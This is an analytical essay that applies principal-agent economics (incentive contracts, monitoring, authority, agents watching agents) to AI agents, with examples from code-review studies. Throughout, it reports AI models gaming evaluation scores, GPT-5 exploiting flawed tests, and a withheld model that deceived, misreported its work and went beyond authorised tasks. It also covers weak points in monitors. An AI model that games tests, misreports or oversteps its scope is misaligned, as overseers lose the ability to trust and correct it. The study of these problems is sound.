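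Even ordinary tests reveal large differences between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan measured how often models gamed the scoring in 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide is useful to buyers, but they should treat low scores with more caution. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored among the best, and peralice found that it almost never cheated in most purpose-built traps but did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to contain exploitable flaws.

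Screening has already kept at least one leading model from the public. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

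Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model OpenAI rejected had become more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A test that measured only completed work would have favoured the rejected model.

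The case shows that tests can still catch a capable model's faults, and that a developer will sometimes act on the results at a commercial cost. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. Its customers could not have made that judgement, which is one argument for outside evaluators. Customers also have to judge GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after shelving 6.1. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The similar scores are less reassuring if the newer model is better at recognising when it is being tested.

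## Incentives: why performance pay does not carry over

A principal who has chosen the wrong agent may still get good work if bad work costs the agent money. Economists have a standard model of what share of the profit the agent should receive. Most of the model's terms describe the agent, so going through them shows where an AI agent differs from a human one.

### The linear contract

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the model in a general form. In its simplest version, a salesman puts in effort e and brings in a profit of x = e + ε. The noise ε, which has mean zero and variance σ², stands for everything he cannot control, such as the state of the market. His employer sees x but not e, so she can base his pay only on x. She pays him a fixed sum α plus a share β of the profit.

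Effort costs the salesman ce²/2 in money terms, which makes each extra unit harder than the last. He also dislikes risk, and r measures how much. The variance of his pay is β²σ², and he would give up rβ²σ²/2 on average to be rid of it. After effort and risk, the job is therefore worth this much to him:

α + βe − ce²/2 − rβ²σ²/2

The contract has to satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires the job to be worth at least as much to the salesman as his outside option, the best he could do elsewhere. The incentive constraint is that he chooses the effort that suits him, whatever the contract specifies. An extra unit of effort earns him β and costs him ce, so he stops at e = β/c. The fixed sum affects whether he takes the job but not how hard he works.

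The employer does not mind risk and keeps e − α − βe on average. When we add the two parties' gains together, the payments between them cancel, leaving e − ce²/2 − rβ²σ²/2. The fixed sum only divides this total, so the best contract is the one that makes the total largest. Putting β/c in place of e gives β/c − β²/2c − rβ²σ²/2, which peaks at

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

If r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 1, the best share is one third. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

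| Share (β) | Effort (e) | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

At a share of one third, a salesman with no outside option needs a fixed sum of about $56 on top of his commission, which averages $111. Together these just compensate him for his effort and risk. The employer keeps the remaining $167 of the $333 average profit. If she could see his effort, she would ask for e = 1 at a flat wage, and the total gain would be $500.

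The best share to pay the agent is smaller when he is more averse to risk, when results are noisier, or when he finds extra effort more burdensome. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that a linear pay rule like this is the best available contract when the agent can continuously adjust his effort as he watches his results accumulate. They think it fits commissions and piece rates calculated over a month or a quarter particularly well.

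### What the terms mean for an AI agent

The noise term in models of performance pay still applies to an AI agent, since its sales depend on the market as much as a salesman's do. The other terms are harder to apply.

A salesman has to give up leisure to work harder, while an AI agent's work uses computing power, which the developer or the user pays for. A shop owner who wants more thorough market research can buy more computing without having to motivate the agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, but that designers might be able to choose an AI agent's reward function so that it never shirks, in which case nobody would need to monitor it or enforce a contract.

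Performance pay for AI agents would require designers to get the reward function right. Thaman's models took shortcuts more often when the honest route got longer. They were not tired, although their behavior could easily be mistaken for laziness, and there is no obvious reason why a commission would have changed it.

It is also doubtful that AI agents are risk-averse. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Korok Ray, 2025) applies the linear contract to AI agents and suggests that a machine might dislike variable pay because a very low payment could use up its budget and force it to power down. This makes sense for an agent that buys its own computing power, but a shop owner's assistant normally runs on someone else's account, so it loses nothing in a bad month.

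An AI agent has no outside option because it cannot resign and work for someone else. Its developer decides whether it works and at what price, so in practice the participation constraint applies to the developer. Companies respond to money, so a shop owner could offer the developer a share of her profits. But the developer would then have to retrain the agent or change its standing instructions, which it is unlikely to do for one shop.

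Incentive pay requires an agent that has a use for money, and Kolt's main objection is that AI agents have none. He quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. Profit-sharing and share options rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack.

Someone could try to give an AI agent an interest in money. Kolt thinks this might become feasible but could make matters worse. Citing the philosopher Matthew Oliver, he explains that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for anyone else, and agency law exists to deal with such conflicts. An employer uses performance pay because her salesman already cares about money, and in the example above she still ends up well short of the $500. It would be odd to give an AI agent the same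 interest just to manage it with the same imperfect contract.

Oliver's argument is weaker if AI agents develop interests of their own during training. Nobody would then need to give them interests, and payment might help restrain the interests they already have.

### Whether language models want money

There is some evidence that language models have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

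They then checked whether a single scale could account for a model's choices. On such a scale, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance s², and the model would choose x over y with probability Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(sₓ² + sᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages one point more than y and both variances are one half, the model would choose x about 84 per cent of the time. These scales predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Inconsistent cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled cases for the largest models.

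In one experiment, the models chose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which each further month of waiting matters less than the one before. People's answers tend to follow the same kind of curve. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. An agent can do this and still be risk-averse, so the result does not mean that r is zero for these models. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money he receives. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an average utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain, so he would prefer a sure $30 to this gamble, which pays $50 on average.

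The study gives some reason to doubt the claim that AI agents have no self-interest. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But these were all stated preferences, and no model earned or lost anything by its answers. Perhaps a model that picks the larger sum is only giving the answer that people usually give. Hadfield and Koh point out that language models learned from economics textbooks and from accounts of how people behave with money. They consider the evidence on AI preferences insufficient, and cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute whether the preferences are stable.

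One of Mazeika and colleagues' tests came closer to measuring behaviour. It asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with each model's own ranking of the options. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, but these were still answers to hypothetical questions. The linear contract applies only if a model values money enough to work differently for it, which the study did not test.

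Researchers have also tested whether offering language models money improves their answers. A social media post in 2023 claimed that models give better answers to users who promise a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an experiment based on this claim, using GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, all now long out of date. The researchers ended the prompt by offering $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response, or by saying that they would not tip. Kolt cites a similar test of ChatGPT by Max Woolf to support the view that AI agents lack self-interest, and notes that work by Joe Carlsmith suggests otherwise.

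In tipping experiments the promised tip is never paid, and testing newer models would not fix this weakness. If answers improved, the model might want money, or the promise might make it imitate the more careful writing that people produce when they are paid. Varying the amount helps a little to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that wanted money should respond more to $1,000 than to $1, but $1,000 for a single answer is also harder to believe. A salesman whose employer never paid him would soon ignore her promises, but a model that starts every conversation afresh cannot find out whether users pay what they promise.

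A better test would give an agent an account that carries over between tasks and something to spend the money on, and then vary the rate of pay. A clear response would show that performance pay could work on that agent, and also that the agent had the kind of interest Oliver warns about.

### Why reward in training is not pay

Developers do reward AI systems during training, but a reward changes behaviour differently from a commission, even though a reward function can look like a pay scheme. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of contracts with reward functions still helps explain why both have gaps.

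A commission gives a salesman a reason to work harder because he already wants money and expects to receive it. It does not change what he wants, so he will probably slow down again if his employer withdraws it. Training an AI model is closer to replacing the salesman with a slightly different one than to paying him, because the reward is only a number that the software uses to adjust the model. The model does not keep or spend the number and need not want it, and the behaviour continues after training ends and the rewards stop.

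Much of the linear contract therefore has no counterpart in training. A developer does not have to persuade a model to take part or compensate it for noisy scores, although noise may make it learn the wrong behavior. The calculation that limited the salesman's share to one third does not apply. A shop owner who uses a finished model cannot reward it in this sense, because only someone who can train the model can change its dispositions.

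Training may still produce an agent that pursues its score, and some of the cheating that METR and Thaman recorded looks like this. The reward function alone cannot show whether this has happened in a particular model. Mazeika and colleagues likewise warn against confusing the reward models that developers use in training with a language model's own values.

Pay does serve as reward when an agent is still learning and payment is part of what it learns from. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a framework for this case. The agent learns how to act in a sequence of situations, while the principal learns to guide it with a series of contracts that promise payments for outcomes the principal can observe. Most earlier work on learning contracts covered a single round or made strict assumptions about what the agent could do.

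Suppose a delivery agent can handle each parcel carefully at a cost of 3 or carelessly at a cost of 1. With careful handling, 90 per cent of parcels arrive intact; with careless handling, 50 per cent do. If the principal pays 4 for each intact parcel, the agent earns an average of 0.6 per parcel after costs by being careful and 1 by being careless. If the payment rises to 6, it earns 2.4 by being careful and 2 by being careless. An agent that tries both often enough will settle on carelessness at the lower payment and care at the higher one, even if it does not understand the contract or know that anyone is paying it.

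The payment works here because the designer made it part of the agent's reward. If the principal raises her offer from 4 to 6 after the agent has stopped learning, the agent will go on handling parcels carelessly unless it learned during training to respond to the size of the offer. Contracts like these seem most useful between agents with different owners, as in Kraus's example of the cleaning robots, where the principal cannot rewrite the other agent's reward function.

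Ray also assumes agents that respond to payment, and he describes them as closer to reinforcement-learning agents than to a language model alone. In his model, a designer chooses how many identical AI agents to put on a team and what share of the output each receives. The team's output becomes harder to measure as the team grows. If the noise grows with the square of the team's size n, the best share for a given team is 1/(1 + rcσ²n²), taking the price of output as 1.

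If rcσ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents, and each agent's share is one half. If σ² quadruples and the designer keeps all ten, the best share drops to one fifth. She does better to cut the team to five, which returns the best share to one half. Ray proves that the best share stays the same after the team is resized whenever the noise grows as a power of the team's size. He concludes that designers should respond to uncertainty by changing the size of the team rather than the incentives.

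The result depends on risk aversion. As r approaches zero, the best team in this model grows without limit, because noise no longer matters. Ray's suggestion that a machine might run out of budget is therefore central to the result, but he does not test it or the assumption that agents respond to money. He mentions the Masumi network, through which AI agents can set prices and pay one another in digital tokens. The network shows that agents can handle money, but not that they respond to it as an incentive.

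A designer who can choose an agent's preferences has less need to pay for good behaviour, but this causes trouble when several principals can do it. Hadfield and Koh discuss bargaining, where it helps to be represented by someone who is not desperate to reach a deal. A principal hiring a human has to find such a negotiator, whereas the user of an AI agent may be able to specify one. Suppose a buyer and a seller would gain a total of $100 from a sale, and each sets an agent to accept no less than $60 of it. The sale will fail even though both agents do exactly what their principals wanted.

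### Selling the firm to the agent

If an AI agent does not mind risk, r is zero and the formula gives β = 1 however noisy the results are, so the agent should keep everything it brings in. With c = 1, the salesman on these terms works at e = 1, earns $1,000 on average and bears an effort cost of $500. He would pay up to $500 in advance for this arrangement. The employer collects her $500 whatever the market does, which is as much as she could have made by watching him work.

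A tenant farmer who pays a fixed rent and keeps the harvest has the kind of contract economists call selling the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such a contract achieves the first-best outcome even if only the agent knows what the work costs, provided that he is risk-neutral and rich enough to pay. Franchises come close to it. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

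When an agent doesn't mind risk, economists' best solution is to sell it the firm, so that its reward is whatever profit its decisions produce. An AI agent might not mind risk, but it has no money to buy the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the sale itself doesn't matter, because ownership is a way of setting the agent's reward function. The equivalent for an AI agent would be for a designer to give it the true human utility function. The designer can't do this because nobody can write that function down, which is also what caused the incentive problem.

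Selling the business to a human salesman avoids this difficulty because the employer's interest in it ends with the sale. If he then ruins the firm's good name, the loss is his. No one has to define the firm's profit in advance either, because what customers pay and suppliers charge determines it. But a user who hands her shop to an AI agent still owns it and has to live with what the agent does to her customers, and the agent cannot learn from any market how much she minds.

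As a partial remedy, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding an AI system on broader measures of a company's success as well as on its specific task. The reward for a system that labels photographs on a social network could also reflect the network's size, advertising revenue, employee retention and press coverage. They cite the case in which Google's software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. A reward based only on label accuracy might penalize this no more than any other labelling error.

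Broader measures would help where harm eventually reaches the company. A shop agent rewarded for five years of profit would have less reason to post fake reviews than one rewarded for this month's sales, because customers may find out. The longer measure would not discourage fake reviews that nobody will ever detect.

### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that even an agent who does not mind risk should often receive less than a full share, because most jobs involve several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. Their best-known example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils answers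 to the state tests to improve her own rating, a human case of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour of test preparation and B₂ the value of an hour of other teaching, which nobody can measure. Each extra hour of test preparation displaces k hours of the rest. Suppose also that teachers do some of the other teaching without a bonus. If risk costs nothing, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

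β = B₁ − kB₂

The bonus should equal the value of the measured work minus the value of whatever it crowds out. Suppose each unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 1 (B₁ = 1) and crowds out half a unit of other teaching (k = ½). The best bonus is then 1 if the other teaching is worthless and ½ if it is as valuable as basic skills. If the other teaching is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

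Even a small bonus can do great damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. The builder cares only about how much he works in total, and will do a certain amount for his fixed fee. Without a bonus, he has no preference about how to divide his attention, so he divides it as the owner asks. In the model, any bonus for speed makes him put all his attention into speed, and the careless work that results is worthless to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely reward punctuality, even though projects often run late. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

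Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to reward design. Their example, "get coffee", sounds like one task but also includes not hurting anyone in the break room. Developers of self-driving cars struggle to reward consideration for other drivers, so they may have to reward speed less than they could. Otherwise, the weak signal for consideration will have no effect. Sometimes it may be best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

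The advice needs some adjustment, because the strength of a reward works differently in training. A salesman weighs his commission against his effort, so a smaller commission produces less effort. If a car's reward function counts only speed, the fastest route still scores highest after every score is halved. For the same reason, the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fall to their minimum however small the reward is. A reward can only be weak relative to something else, such as another reward or the penalty that developers often add for moving a language model too far from its earlier behaviour.

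The case for a fixed salary also depends on the teacher doing some good teaching without a bonus. The boat in OpenAI's racing game would have learned nothing without a reward. A language model is more like the teacher, because it has already learned from human writing and earlier training how people expect a task to be done. Heavy rewards for measurable results could crowd out what it learned. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero is consistent with that but does not prove it.

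One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's two alternatives to adjusting the bonus is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then give the first person strong incentives without drawing effort away from the other tasks. Similarly, a retailer could use one AI agent, trained hard on accuracy, to forecast demand and another to answer complaints. This fails if the tasks affect each other, for instance if the forecasts improve when the shop makes it difficult to return goods.

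The other alternative is to restrict what the agent may do. An employer can make a task more attractive by removing competing tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom expect firms to rely on such restrictions where performance is hard to assess. Restrictions carry over to AI agents better than pay does because they work whether or not the agent wants money. When Thaman limited the models' access to files and tightened the checks, exploits became much rarer without any change in reward.

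### Failures of competence

Kolt's other objection is that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense lacks the right motive, and better-designed pay might supply one. But an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to do better. The management scholar John Hendry had made a similar point about people. He thought economists were too quick to suspect dishonesty in people who were honest but incompetent.

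To make the objection precise, suppose each unit of effort in the linear contract produces θ units of profit instead of one. The agent then works at e = θβ/c, and the best share becomes θ²/(θ² + rcσ²). With the earlier figures and θ = 1, this is one third. If θ is 0.1, because the agent is poor at the job, the best share is about 0.5 per cent. A larger share would expose the agent to more risk and produce almost nothing in return. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best share is still 100 per cent, but the total gain is $5, compared with $500 when θ = 1.

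People can partly escape this limit, because a salesman on commission has a reason to take a course or ask a colleague for help, which raises θ. An AI agent whose training has finished can also look things up and ask for help, but whether it does depends on how its developer trained it or what the user told it, and offering it a share of the profits is unlikely to change that.

However, the division between motive and competence leaves out some of the most troubling cases. When GPT-5 passed tests in *ImpossibleBench* by violating the specification, it did not lack skill, since exploiting a flawed test often takes some ingenuity. There is also no sign that it wanted anything a principal could have offered it instead. It had a tendency, probably acquired in training, to get the test to pass. Bonuses and training courses are meant for agents who would behave well if they were paid to or knew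 how. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and refer the task to a person helped more than anything else on the software projects.

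## Monitoring: why watching the agent is not enough

A shop owner who cannot pay an AI agent to behave well can still watch what it does. She might read its messages to customers, go through its purchases, or ask someone else to. Watching an employee helps partly because his pay and job can depend on what she sees. These may not influence an AI agent, so the benefit of watching it depends much more on what she does with the information.

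### What a signal is worth

The landlord in the sharecropping example sees only the harvest, which reflects the weather as well as the tenant's work. He could also visit the farm. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when such extra information, which he calls a signal, can improve a contract based on the result alone.

Write x for the result, y for the signal and a for the agent's action. The signal is uninformative if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

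f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action appears only in the second factor, which does not contain y, so someone who already knows the harvest learns nothing more about the tenant's work from y. In every other case the signal y is informative, and Holmstrom proves that a contract using it can make both parties strictly better off, however noisy the signal is.

His proof concerns an agent who dislikes risk. A better signal lets the principal motivate the agent while exposing him to less risk. The same logic applies to the poor tenant who does not mind risk but cannot pay the landlord anything. Diligence costs this tenant $10 in effort and raises the chance of a good harvest from 40 to 80 per cent. Suppose the landlord visits once and pays a bonus only if the fields look tidy and the harvest is good. For a given level of effort, tidiness and the harvest are independent.

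| Chance of tidy fields if diligent | Chance of tidy fields if careless | Bonus needed | Average pay for diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | No visit | $25.00 | $20.00 |
| 50% | 50% | $50.00 | $20.00 |
| 50% | 45% | $45.45 | $18.18 |
| 90% | 30% | $16.67 | $12.00 |

If tidiness has nothing to do with effort, the visit saves the landlord nothing. A barely informative glance saves him $1.82, and a good look saves him $8. Holmstrom's result assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, so the landlord should skip the visit if it costs more than it saves. The proof also uses the first-order approach, which considers only whether the agent would gain from a small change in his action. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that covers large changes too.

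Principals can save on monitoring by investigating only at random or after a bad result. Holmstrom notes that if a check reveals the action precisely and the penalty can be high enough, even a tiny chance of a check will keep the agent honest. A tenant who saves $10 by slacking gains nothing on average if he faces a 5 per cent chance of a check and a $200 fine if caught, so the landlord gets diligent work all year while paying for very few visits.

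Random checks achieve much less with an agent that does not care about a fine. Suppose a shop agent mishandles one of the 1,000 orders it handles each day, and the owner checks 5 per cent of them. The prospect of a check does not make the agent more careful, so she will catch about one bad order in 20 and the other 19 will reach customers. The checks still help if she can get the fault repaired, because a repair, unlike a reprimand to one employee, can reach every copy of the agent. Checks work best for faults with a pattern. If the agent mishandles every order with a foreign address, a day's sample will probably reveal it.

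### Checking an expert

In an early paper on moral hazard that Kolt quotes, Arrow pointed out that a principal chooses an agent for his specialised knowledge and so "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". A company that hires an outside engineer, for instance, may not know enough to tell whether he has met the safety standards. Sometimes nobody can judge the agent's work, as when an investment adviser makes a recommendation and the information or standards needed to evaluate it don't exist yet.

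Kolt expects AI agents to make monitoring harder, in part because of their speed and scale. An employee might answer 50 customers a day, while copies of one agent could answer 50,000. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 working days, to read them all.

Some of the work is also hard to judge at any speed. Kolt gives the example of running an online shop. If sales fall by 5 per cent after the agent changes supplier, the owner cannot tell whether they would have fallen further with the old one. Kolt adds that AI agents may behave unexpectedly because they combine new abilities with odd weaknesses and are vulnerable to attacks. Supervisors tend to look for failures they have seen before, so an owner who watches for overspending may not check whether the agent has started answering customers in another shop's name.

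Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Kolt also quotes, see a circularity in asking people to monitor "systems designed to improve on human performance". If the owner could judge every price better than the agent, she would have little reason to let it set prices. Kolt concludes that heavy reliance on human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of using AI agents. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight in some settings.

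The circularity does not affect every task. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person who could not work out the shortest delivery route for 40 parcels can still see whether a proposed route visits all 40 addresses and is shorter than last week's. People also delegate work they could do themselves because they want to save time. They are competent to check it, although checking uses up some of the time they saved. Human oversight is weakest where the agent's advantage lies in its judgement and the result comes late or never. The user who wants to make $1 million can verify that the agent has kept within her $100,000, but not that it chose the best product to sell.

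### Formal and real authority

A principal may have to approve a proposal she cannot judge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But in the paper's model, if she knows too little about the alternatives and his interests are not too far from hers, she does better to approve what he suggests, because her own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

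One might conclude that she should inform herself as thoroughly as she can. Aghion and Tirole find that this has a cost beyond her own time, because a well-informed principal weakens the agent's incentive to gather information. In the model, the principal learns which project suits her best with probability E and then chooses it. If she learns nothing and the agent is informed, which happens with probability e, his favourite project goes ahead and is worth b to him. Her favourite is worth βb to him on average. His utility is therefore

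Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

where g(e) is what it costs him to find out. Raising e brings him a benefit at the rate (1 − E)b, which shrinks as E grows. He does less research because she is more likely to overrule him.

Suppose a retailer asks a buyer to find a new product. The best product would earn her $100, and the buyer's favourite would earn her $80 on average. Let b be 9 and g(e) be 5e², so he chooses e = 0.9(1 − E).

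| Chance that she is informed (E) | Chance that he is informed (e) | Her average gain, before the cost of her own research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | $72.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.675 | $65.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | $68.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | $79.50 |

The retailer is worse off if she does a little research of her own, even if it costs her nothing, because she loses more from the buyer's reduced effort than she gains from what she learns. The result depends on how well their interests match. If the buyer's favourite earned her only $40, raising E from zero to 0.25 would increase her gain from $36 to $45.25.

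This discouragement should matter less with AI agents, since a user can have one do the research however often she overrules it. This considerably weakens one of the classical reasons for leaving an agent alone. Training could bring the discouragement back if a developer rewarded an agent only when people accepted its proposals, because the agent would then get very little reward for doing research for a principal who usually overruled it.

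Aghion and Tirole's account of overload applies more directly to AI agents. A principal who supervises too many activities has little time to learn about each, so she endorses many projects that do not suit her. Urgent decisions have the same effect because they leave her no time to investigate. AI agents produce more proposals and produce them faster, so they can gain real authority even if a person must still approve everything they do.

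### What happened to code review

Software companies keep good records of who approved what. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

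Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
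| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the earlier level, there were 310 at the later level, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The remaining human review became less thorough. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This looks very like Aghion and Tirole's rubber-stamping. Reviewers kept the formal right to refuse, but gave their limited attention to about the same small number of cases as before.

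He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the lost review may never have caught much. But these measures count only faults that somebody has noticed and dealt with. He and colleagues warn that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, which made it an unusually favourable place to try this.

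AI-written code was as likely as other code to receive a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code. The study by He and colleagues found no such difference in rounds, but both studies suggest that AI-written code takes up more of a reviewer's attention, which makes the shortage worse.

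The evidence is more mixed in open-source software, where anyone can read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations, where about 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI by the end of the period. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, and this rate barely changed. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors whom the study classes as "fleet operators", the rate was already below average in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, before such AI tools were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent.

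Review rates measure how often people look at the work, which is only an upper limit on how often they can catch a fault. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how heavy volume can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Some developers have given up on human review altogether. The paper quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

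### Agents watching agents

If people cannot read everything, they could have other agents do it. Economists considered this long before AI agents existed. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, observes that agents may easily obtain information that is hard for the principal to get.

Varian's main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. Village moneylenders knew their clients, while outside lenders could not afford to investigate people who wanted to borrow $70, so the moneylenders might charge 150 per cent interest a year. Grameen lent to groups of five. Two members could borrow first, the next two could apply if those two repaid, and the fifth came last, so members had good reason to choose reliable partners and press them to pay. According to figures Varian cites, the bank recovered 98 per cent of its loans, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for conventional lenders.

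Varian also asks whether good borrowers would take a bribe to let a bad one join. Suppose each dollar lent to a good borrower produces V dollars, and a dollar lent to a bad one produces nothing. The bank interviews one member at random and then lends to the whole group or to nobody. A bad applicant can offer the others his entire loan. If everyone borrows at once, they will turn him down only if V is more than 2. If they borrow in turn, they can lose their own loans if he doesn't repay, so V only has to exceed 1 + 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of good members. With four good members, that threshold is about 1.33.

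AI agents can also monitor one another by reading each other's files and messages, which takes seconds. Grameen's borrowers watched each other carefully because they had loans to lose, but an AI monitor has nothing comparable at stake, so how carefully it watches depends on its training and instructions. Fining it for missing a fault would raise the same difficulty as fining the agent it watches.

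Varian's analysis of monitors also applies differently to AI agents. A principal gains more from a monitor who makes the right action a dollar cheaper for the agent than from one who makes the wrong action a dollar more expensive. Both strengthen the agent's incentive, but only the first makes the job more attractive, which lets the principal pay less. An AI agent doesn't need to be persuaded to take the job, so this advantage disappears. Helping may still work better than policing for other reasons, as it did when GPT-5 could refer a flawed test to a person.

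AI monitors are part of the effort to develop scalable oversight, meaning supervision that can keep up with increasingly capable AI systems. Kolt considers these monitors promising but potentially perilous. They can reduce how much a person has to review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions, or about 100. A person now has 109 alerts to examine instead of 10,000 actions. But only about one alert in 12 is genuine, and someone who has dismissed the last 11 may not read the next one carefully.

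The programmers' experience suggests AI monitors have not yet relieved the pressure on people. *Level Up!* found in a survey that developers who used AI review said it improved quality and speed, but did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the heaviest load may have been the most likely to adopt the tools. At He and colleagues' company, automated review covered most of the code within months of the mandate, but they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers.

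A monitor can also share the flaws of the agent it watches, which makes it miss more faults and can mislead the principal about how many it has missed. With two monitors, she can estimate the number of undetected faults by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one monitor finds 30 faults in a month's work, the other finds 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's faults, so it presumably finds about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 40. Together they found 35, so about five remain undetected.

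The calculation assumes that the two monitors' misses are unrelated. If both run on the same model and neither can recognise a certain kind of fraud, there could be 60 more cases of it and the estimate would still be 40. Using different models only reduces the problem, since they often make the same mistakes too, as Reid and colleagues reported. A principal could test her monitors by planting faults in the work and counting how many they find, but this covers only the kinds of fault she has thought of.

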